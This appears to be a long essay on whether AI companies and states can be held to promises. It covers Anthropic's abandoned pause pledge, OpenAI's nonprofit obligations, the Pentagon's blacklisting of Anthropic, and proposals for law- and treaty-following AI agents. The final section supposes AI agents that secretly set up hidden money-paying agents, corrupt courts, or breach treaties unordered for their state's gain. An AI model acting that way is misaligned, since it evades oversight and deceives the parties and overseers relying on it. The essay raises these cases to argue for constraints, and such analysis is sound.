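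George Washington is the usual example. He resigned his command in December 1783, even though parts of his unpaid army had been close to mutiny and might have followed him against Congress. His values probably influenced that decision more than any penalty Congress could have imposed. But Congress had to trust him with the army for eight years before it learned whether he would give it up. Other generals, such as Napoleon, kept the power they had won, although their supporters had thought them equally trustworthy.

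A recipient may study the promiser for years, as Washington's colleagues did, or examine how he behaves when he thinks nobody is watching. AI developers try something similar when they train values into their systems and then test how the systems behave. These methods show how the promiser behaves while others can still restrain him, but a calculating promiser who hopes to become too strong to restrain has good reason to behave well until he is.

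States add another difficulty, because the person who makes the promise often isn't the one who has to keep it. Boris Yeltsin signed the Budapest memorandum for Russia, and Vladimir Putin, like Vanberg's switched players, faced a promise that somebody else had made.

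## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

AI companies are young, so the people who made a promise are often still in charge when it becomes inconvenient. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, said it would stop building more powerful systems if it couldn't keep them safe. In February 2026 the company, still led by chief executive Dario Amodei, rewrote its policy and removed that promise.

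### The pledge

Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophes such as an AI system helping someone kill thousands of people. Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed its own models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic became able to build models that it could not yet protect as required, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

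A pause would come about in the following way.

1. Anthropic tests a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grows fourfold.
2. The tests are meant to give a warning before the model reaches the next level.
3. If there is a warning and the next level's protections against theft are ready, Anthropic switches them on and continues training.
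4. If the protections aren't ready, it stops training and checks whether the warning was a false alarm.
5. If the danger is real, training stays stopped until the protections are in place. If the model has already passed the next level, Anthropic locks it away and considers deleting it.

The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It said in a footnote that other companies' having dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in support of a British government proposal, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

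Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that had no veto. The company had to publish any change before acting on it but, like Hobbes's sovereign, kept the power to release itself from its promise to the public.

The 2023 policy gave readers some reason to think the company would use this power sparingly. Anthropic expected most changes to be small. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, it would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as it could.

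### A footnote about rivals

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, made the exception much wider. Under this version, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reasoning was that its own models would add little to the danger in that case. It would then also admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them.

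If a rival had released a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, with no protection against misuse, the 2023 policy would still have required Anthropic to hold back a similar model until its safeguards were ready. The 2024 policy would have let Anthropic release its model and argue that the damage was already done. Anthropic made this change in a footnote, while the main text still said that it would pause training, and even delete a model, if it couldn't protect the model. Anthropic kept the footnote in version 2.1, in March 2025.

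The company also adjusted smaller rules. According to the policy history on its website (Anthropic, 2026), it once finished a round of tests three days late, disclosed this, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it switched on its level 3 protections for the first time and decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, because few employees could steal one and the main danger came from large numbers of users.

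### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its level 3 protections in the first group. It moved most of the stronger measures for more dangerous models, such as security that could stop most government hackers, to the second group, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

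Two kinds of publication partly replaced the promise to pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's goals for its safety work. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress on these goals but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess how dangerous Anthropic's models are and explain why the company thinks their benefits justify the risks. An outside reviewer must examine a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would need. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the average pace from 2018 to 2024.

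The company still promised to delay its work in some situations, which it listed in an appendix on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or beat the rivals' safety, and delay until it can |
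| A rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which one rival is careless. Anthropic did not promise to delay in that case, although it was the situation that worried the company most.

The promise in the second row works somewhat like Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with a copy of itself. The promise can influence a rival only if the rival would rather everyone be careful than everyone race, and if each company can see what the other is doing. This is hard to see because a company may keep its most advanced models internal.

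In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards for future models, which it could lower if its rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if its rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### Anthropic's reasons

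Anthropic (2026), the post announcing the new version, describes the old policy as a partial success. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but this had not happened.

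One reason was that nobody could say exactly when a model had crossed a threshold. Claude could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the model would help someone make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The threshold for automated research had also become unclear. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of one of its entry-level researchers, but admitted that this judgment was more subjective than it would like.

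The company also doubted that it could meet the highest standards by itself. It cited a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, which describes the strongest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in economic growth and competition than in safety.

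The main argument in the policy itself is that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This is a reasonable worry, though Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen". The company dropped the promise before any rival had forced the choice, because it expected that keeping it would become too damaging.

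Competition can determine whether a company keeps a promise to pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would lose 100 from a six-month pause if its rivals carried on and 20 if they paused too, and that it would lose 50 in trust if it broke the promise. By Hobbes's punishment test, the company keeps its promise if its rivals pause and breaks it if they don't. A regulator that made all of them pause would reduce the loss from pausing, and angrier customers and employees would increase the loss from breaking the promise.

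### Karnofsky's case against the mast

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had worked with the evaluation group METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change the next month. He accepts that Anthropic let people think it was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did, and thinks it should never have given that impression.

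His main objection is that nobody can foresee when a pause will be wise. He thinks a company should sometimes pause even if its rivals don't, depending on its evidence of danger and whether politicians would listen, but he doubts that anyone could write those conditions down in advance. A company that paused too early might seem to have given a false alarm, while its rivals raised money and hired its staff.

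Karnofsky also thinks a target is useful only if it is within reach. The level 3 protections were difficult but possible, and people in different departments worked together on them because they were a public goal that the leadership supported. The next level probably meant protecting models against hackers working for foreign governments. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance they would need this protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in that time without stopping or nearly stopping the company's other work.

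The promise also put pressure on employees to conclude that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because concluding that it had would force the company to slow down or pause. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. This problem arises whenever the promiser also judges whether the promise's conditions have been met. Anthropic could have let an outsider decide, but then it would have had to trust the outsider with a decision that could stop its business.

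### Was a promise broken?

Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic who is active in AI safety debates, replied that the company's employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. When he complained that the company was speeding up AI development, they had offered the policy as the commitment he should hold them to. Other critics said people had chosen jobs partly because of the promise.

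The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic broke a promise that people relied on. In his view, the company benefited from the promise while it lasted, and dropping it will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change early, which he considers much better than quietly ignoring the policy later. But he thinks the company should now speak of its intentions and stop using the word "commitment".

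Karnofsky answers that the company always had the right to revise the policy and had warned readers, in the footnote about rivals, what might happen. He would have expected large changes to such a new kind of document. He also says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who relied on it. But Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes that much of the original text and many employees' statements made the promise sound far firmer than it turned out to be. He calls this poor judgment and includes himself in the criticism.

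The written record supports each side on a different point. Anthropic followed its own procedure by getting the board's approval and publishing the new policy, so it did not break the old one in the way that Philip II broke a loan contract. It was more like the sovereign who must change the law before littering. But although the policy could be changed, Anthropic had told readers in 2023 to expect small changes, and had said that its rivals' conduct would be no excuse. Anyone who had relied on the policy since it appeared had good reason to feel misled in 2026.

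Hardly anyone in this dispute wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka wants the company to stop developing more powerful AI, but he thinks the old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it. He and Mowshowitz want the company to lose some trust for making the promise and then dropping it. Mowshowitz adds that anger over breaking the promise was the only thing enforcing it.

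Karnofsky would prefer people to ask whether a change is good, without starting from a strong suspicion of any change that loosens a promise. But a promise is most useful when the promiser has come to believe that breaking it would be better. If a company loses nothing by dropping a promise it sincerely regrets, other people learn little more from its promises than what it currently intends to do. Karnofsky is right, though, that punishing every change would also keep companies from dropping bad policies.

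Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the footnote to escape, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, partly because a company that relied on the footnote would have had a reason to understate how much danger it was adding. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they still expect the change to make the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept by itself without much sacrifice, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a rule requiring board approval to release very capable models.

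### What happened next

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company was still free to pause whenever it thought this was right. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix on competitors does not cover. These statements give some indication of the company's intentions, but it did not need permission to pause, and it would not break a promise by deciding against it.

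A change in April probably matters more. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. This gives someone other than the company's managers a power that the managers can't simply ignore. But it only lets the trust have the evidence examined, and the trust still can't stop the board from changing the policy.

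The company also kept changing its definition of a highly capable model. By July, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly included automated research. A model would not qualify if AI greatly sped up the work but other obstacles kept the overall rate of progress steady. Anthropic's stated reason was that the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress. But the promises to delay in the first two rows of the table apply only to highly capable models, so the company can change when those promises take effect by changing the definition.

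Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and includes a review by Claude of one of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met one of its goals almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards and comparing the results with those of outside researchers paid to do the same work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish policy proposals on how fast AI should be developed.

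In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported on November 30. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reports that the company had activated part of its policy shortly before selling shares to the public.

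The pause looks a lot like what Anthropic promised in 2023, though that promise covered training as well as release. It is good evidence that a developer may hold back its models nine months after giving up its promise to do so. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic will do next time, because the people who decided to pause can also decide to resume. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Since February, outsiders have had to rely mainly on Anthropic's willingness.

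### Other companies' pledges

Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026, and many had used Anthropic's as a model. Williams and Freund worry that some of them will follow Anthropic in weakening their promises but not in publishing more about their risks. AI companies also made voluntary pledges at the White House in July 2023, and six companies made pledges there on September 29, 2026. Anyone who relies on such a pledge needs to know who can change it and what a company would lose by breaking it.

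California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but neither law makes a promise to pause binding. Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and the company can still rewrite it.

### Who could have held Anthropic to it?

No outsider could force Anthropic to keep its promise. Its board could release the company from it at any time, and people who objected could only complain, resign or take their business elsewhere. Anthropic lost some trust because of their criticism, but it evidently expected to lose more by keeping the promise. The case therefore supports the old claim that a promise needs an enforcer, at least when keeping it would mean falling behind a competitor.

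Anthropic's promise doesn't test the claim that the strongest actor can't bind itself, because Anthropic was far from the strongest actor. It feared its rivals, and the US government was strong enough to punish it in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Congress could have acted as the outside enforcer by passing a law that required every American developer to pause under the conditions Anthropic had described, but it had not done so.

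A company far ahead of its rivals would lose less by pausing, since it could stop for six months and still be in front. This is probably why Anthropic felt able to retain its promise to delay if it has a clear lead. But the company itself would decide whether it was ahead and whether its argument for safety was strong enough, and by then fewer people might be able to punish it for deciding in its own favor.

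## OpenAI's nonprofit promises and Anthropic's limits on military use: companies facing courts and a state

Nobody outside Anthropic could make it keep its promise to pause. Its rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made its early promises as a charity. In American states, the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, can legally hold charities to their purpose.

OpenAI's founders set it up in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. Its founding certificate committed it to developing AI for the public benefit and ruled out running the organization for anyone's private gain. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI added that its main duty was to humanity and promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power".

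In the Charter, OpenAI also makes an unusual promise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

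OpenAI could easily escape this promise. It would decide for itself whether a rival had the right values and how close the rival was, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". A rival that got no help would have no contract to sue on. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published that April no longer include the promise.

OpenAI has also changed the description of its mission on its tax forms six times in nine years, according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Willison (2026) compared the versions in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that the 2024 form dropped any mention of safety and kept only one sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A tax form only describes a charity's purpose, so these edits did not release OpenAI from any obligation. Changing the purpose itself is harder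 because OpenAI can't decide that alone.

### Acting for all of humanity

A charity makes its promises to the public, and no single member of the public is owed enough to sue over them, so the law lets an attorney general sue on everyone's behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even those incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so it answers to both attorneys general.

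This arrangement answers two of Hobbes's objections. OpenAI's directors can't release the charity from its obligation to the public, because the obligation isn't owed to them. If they try, someone can take them to court.

The directors were less effective enforcers. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise the money it needed for computing. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The board had the legal right to fire him, but it could not run the company without the staff.

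In 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control altogether. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review that October, and she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. It agreed to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, and to leave the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions that include the following:

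- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' money.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
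- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to moving either headquarters out of the state.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sends disputes to a San Francisco court and lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

### How the conditions could fail

The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, and the memorandum does not stop the nonprofit's board from giving them up. California would probably get its 21 days' notice first. That would give the attorney general time to go to court, but the memorandum does not give him a veto.

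The people who would use the nonprofit's powers also have reasons not to. Only two of its directors have to stay off the company's board, so the others may end up supervising themselves. OpenAI estimates that the nonprofit's endowment is worth about $130 billion, according to the Fletcher School. Most of that is presumably a stake in the company, so halting an important model could make the charity much poorer. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try once, in 2023, but the outcome tends to support his view.

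OpenAI's Charter promises to help a safer rival, but the two states' conditions treat the Charter differently. Delaware says the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, while California requires the company only to publish the Charter. An attorney general could cite the promise in court, but would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI had misjudged both the rival's values and its chances of success.

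The attorneys general can also release OpenAI from the memorandum by written agreement with the company, and the public has no say. California also had economic interests in the deal. The memorandum cites thousands of jobs, more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy, and tax revenue, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California. There is no sign that Bonta traded safety for jobs, but OpenAI could threaten to leave the state in a later dispute, and his successor would have to weigh that threat.

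### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, tried to enforce its promises himself. Donors usually can't hold a charity to its promises after they give. Musk argued that OpenAI had taken his money on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit, and a federal judge let the case go to trial. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

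Musk also owns a competing AI company, so he stood to gain from weakening OpenAI whether or not it had wronged the public. A rival has the money and the motive to bring a case that an attorney general might avoid. But Musk could also have settled the case on terms that suited him and did nothing for anyone else.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute was with a much stronger outside party, the U.S. government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contracts. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

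In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

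Anthropic had publicly promised not to supply Claude for these uses, and the department's suppliers had agreed to terms that ruled them out. Only Anthropic could release the military from those terms, just as only Philip II's bankers could forgive his debts. The department could perhaps have broken the terms in secret, but it asked to be released, which suggests that even an unenforced clause was an obstacle for its lawyers and contractors.

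On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until five o'clock on the 27th to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Anthropic's new policy, without the promise to pause, also took effect on the 24th.

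Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the ban, and the company estimated it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

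### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

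Some of Lin's evidence came from the government's own conduct. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security a few days before he declared Anthropic a danger to national security. The day after the designation, the official who had written the justification for it emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a military operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin took this to mean that accepting the department's terms would not have saved Anthropic. Threats work badly under those conditions because, as Schelling pointed out, the target has to believe it will be safe if it gives in.

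The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the other designation and in April refused to suspend it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges were unwilling to manage the military's access to AI during an active conflict when the harm was mainly financial and fell on one company. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

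| | California ruling, August 27 | Washington ruling, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work as needed |
| Does the company's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Claude stays out of the department's systems |

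Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the Washington opinion, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as accepting that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but he held that the law applies to a company's conduct regardless of its motives. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department will need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress meant the law to cover deliberate and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

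On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

The government has a reasonable argument about who should set limits on military use. Hegseth objected to giving a supplier a veto over military operations, and voters can remove a president but not Amodei. The government's lawyer also told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic had no obvious way to guarantee that it would never add a third limit to its first two. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal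 Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may turn down the government's business, but may not supply a vital system and keep control over how the government lawfully uses it.

This argument justifies buying from someone else, which Lin agreed the department was free to do. It's a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on non-military work. A company that refuses a customer's terms can normally expect to lose that customer, but a boycott like this also discourages every other company from refusing the department's terms.

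### An enforcer who wants the promise broken

Hobbes's punishment test assumed that outsiders would punish a promiser only for breaking a promise. An outsider may also punish the promiser for keeping it. Let H be the size of that punishment and q the chance that it happens. With the earlier symbols, the promise now holds if

p × F ≥ G + q × H.

In an example with invented figures, a company would gain a $200 million contract by dropping a limit on how customers use its product, but expects the resulting loss of trust to cost it $500 million. The state then threatens a boycott that would cost the company $2 billion.

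| Chance of the boycott (q) | Expected loss from dropping the limit (p × F) | What dropping it gains or saves (G + q × H) | Does the company keep the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 200 | Yes |
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 1,200 | No |
| 1 in 10, because courts will probably stop it | 500 | 400 | Yes |

Independent courts can therefore protect a promise without ordering anyone to keep it, by making it less likely that a stronger party can punish the promiser. With these numbers, the company keeps the limit as long as the chance of a boycott is no more than 15%.

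Anthropic refused before any court had ruled. It may have expected to win, thought that customers and employees would reward it, or cared about the two limits. These motives are hard to separate. In the same week, it gave up its promise to pause, though nobody was forcing it to, and kept the two limits despite the government's threat to punish it. The penalties alone would not have predicted these choices. One possible reason is that a pause would have stopped its main work, whereas the two limits had affected only a small part of its business before Hegseth's threat.

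### What each outsider wanted

| Outsider | What it wanted | What restrained it | Could it let the company off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two attorneys general | Nonprofit control and safety, with OpenAI staying in California | Courts, voters and the state's interest in OpenAI's jobs and taxes | Yes, in a settlement |
| Musk | $150 billion and OpenAI's founding promises, while running a rival | A judge and jury | Only from his own claims |
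| The Department of War | Claude for every lawful use | Courts, acts of Congress and its own need for good AI | Yes, in return for the terms it wanted |

Jennings and Bonta made OpenAI keep more of its original promise than it had planned to, while Hegseth used federal power to try to make Anthropic abandon a limit it had set itself. A company could face both kinds of pressure at once. If OpenAI's safety committee halted a model that the Pentagon wanted, Delaware and California might defend the decision while the federal government punished the company for it. The states would probably lose if Congress had given the Pentagon the power to demand the model.

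### What the companies still depend on

OpenAI and Anthropic are still subject to courts and governments. They depend on them, and on other people whom governments can influence, for several things:

- Both companies exist under Delaware law, and judges there can overrule their directors.
- Their leaders, most of their staff and their headquarters are in the United States, within reach of its courts and police.
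- They need courts to enforce their contracts with customers and suppliers.
- They need enormous amounts of computing, much of it from other companies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.
- They need investors, some of whom contacted Anthropic with worries during the dispute.
- Many of their customers sell to the government and would drop a supplier to keep doing so.

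The government depends on the companies too. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he delivered his ultimatum, and he gave the military six months to stop using it. By April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, its new model for finding security flaws. As AI becomes more important to governments, banning a developer will hurt them more. They may prefer to compel it to cooperate, which would work only while the developer still needed something they could take away.

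Anthropic's two limits existed only as written terms, so the government could attack them by pressuring the company. If a model were trained to refuse orders that broke those limits, its maker would not have to resist each order itself. But the appeals court counted Anthropic's power to shape Claude through training as part of the risk, so a company that trained a military model to refuse such orders might give the Pentagon a stronger reason to exclude it.

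## Proposals for AI systems and chips that would refuse their owner

Some researchers want to hold powerful actors to their promises by building AI that refuses to help break them.

Suppose two companies, X and Y, are racing to build AI that can do most human work, and both would rather slow down. They consider a deal in which each meets a minimum safety standard and they share the profits. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, argues that X would probably refuse to sign because it can foresee how Y might evade the deal once Y has powerful AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. If Y told an agent to maximize the value of Y's shares, the agent could create a second one that earns money in secret and mails cheques directly to Y's shareholders. X would struggle to claim any of that money because it would never pass through Y. Y's agent could also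 corrupt the courts, so that X couldn't win even a strong case at a reasonable cost.

O'Keefe proposes that both companies use only AI agents that obey the law and treat the agreement as binding on themselves. A neutral inspector would check the agents and how each company trains them, and would be sworn to secrecy so that nobody could use the visits for spying. Neither company would be allowed to use AI against the other in court unless both had the same AI. If a term was unclear, the agents would follow whichever reading restricted them more.

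The inspection doesn't have to be perfect. If slowing down would cost X 10 and its share of Y's profits would be worth 40, X expects to gain from signing as long as it thinks the chance that Y's agents will pay is above one in four. O'Keefe thinks the deal would be much more reliable than Y's word, though it could still fail.

### Henchmen and law-abiding agents

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea more widely, above all to government. It contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their owner and treat the law as one more risk. A good henchman avoids crimes that the police could easily trace to its owner. In effect, it applies Hobbes's punishment test on the owner's behalf, so the stronger the owner becomes, the more laws it will break. A law-following agent refuses to break the law even when nobody could punish its owner. O'Keefe's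 earlier definition, in *Law-Following AI 1*, requires the agent to obey the law whether or not its owner wants it to.

Older proposals would have translated a short list of laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI models can read statutes and court decisions. They care most about the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and might let an agent take some legal risks. In government, where immunity often protects officials from lawsuits, they want anyone who deploys an agent to prove beforehand that it follows the law. The idea is still new, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes discussions among more than forty scholars without claiming that they agreed.

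Law-following AI agents could restore a check that a ruler removes when he replaces officials with machines. If a president ordered them to arrest his opponents illegally, they would all refuse at once, whereas human clerks have to guess whether their colleagues will refuse too. But the agents would follow whatever law is in force. Like Muñoz's ban on littering, they would make a sovereign change the law before acting against it. They would also do little for foreigners whom the law doesn't protect. If Congress had passed the 2025 tariffs itself, a law-following agent would have helped to collect them.

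### Agents that follow a treaty

A treaty is a better text for binding a government because one state can't rewrite it alone. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose AI agents that carry out a state's orders except where these would break a particular treaty. They argue that without such agents, AI will make treaties harder to trust. A human official might leak an illegal order, or refuse it for fear of foreign sanctions or later prosecution. Fear of punishment would not stop an AI agent without this constraint. The agent might even break a treaty without orders because it calculated that its state would gain, and other governments would struggle to tell whether anyone had ordered the breach.

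Maas and Olasunkanmi describe how a treaty-following agent might check a plan before acting.

1. It looks for anything in the goal or the plan that might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law, or the rulings of a tribunal that the treaty names.
4. It estimates how likely the plan is to be a breach and compares this with the risk that the treaty allows.
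5. It then refuses or goes ahead.

An AI system that reads ordinary language could help with promises that are too vague for an ordinary machine. It could at least consider whether a threat to cut off gas counts as the economic pressure that Russia promised not to use against Ukraine. AI systems were already fairly good at this kind of work in 2025, when researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The judges gave the arguments average to superior marks but found the legal analysis weaker than the organization.

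An agent can be good at legal argument without being neutral. Government lawyers often choose whichever defensible reading suits their government, and each state would probably want its agents to do the same. The reasons an agent writes down may also differ from what produced its answer. And because the way states apply a treaty counts as evidence of what it means, a state could flood the internet with false evidence of how the treaty is applied. A pro-Russian network was already publishing as many as 10,000 articles a day in 2025, probably to influence chatbots. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest limiting the agents to authenticated records, which seems sensible. They leave open when a state should be able to withdraw. If it can leave on a year's notice, as NATO members can, the treaty binds its agents for only a year after it gives notice.

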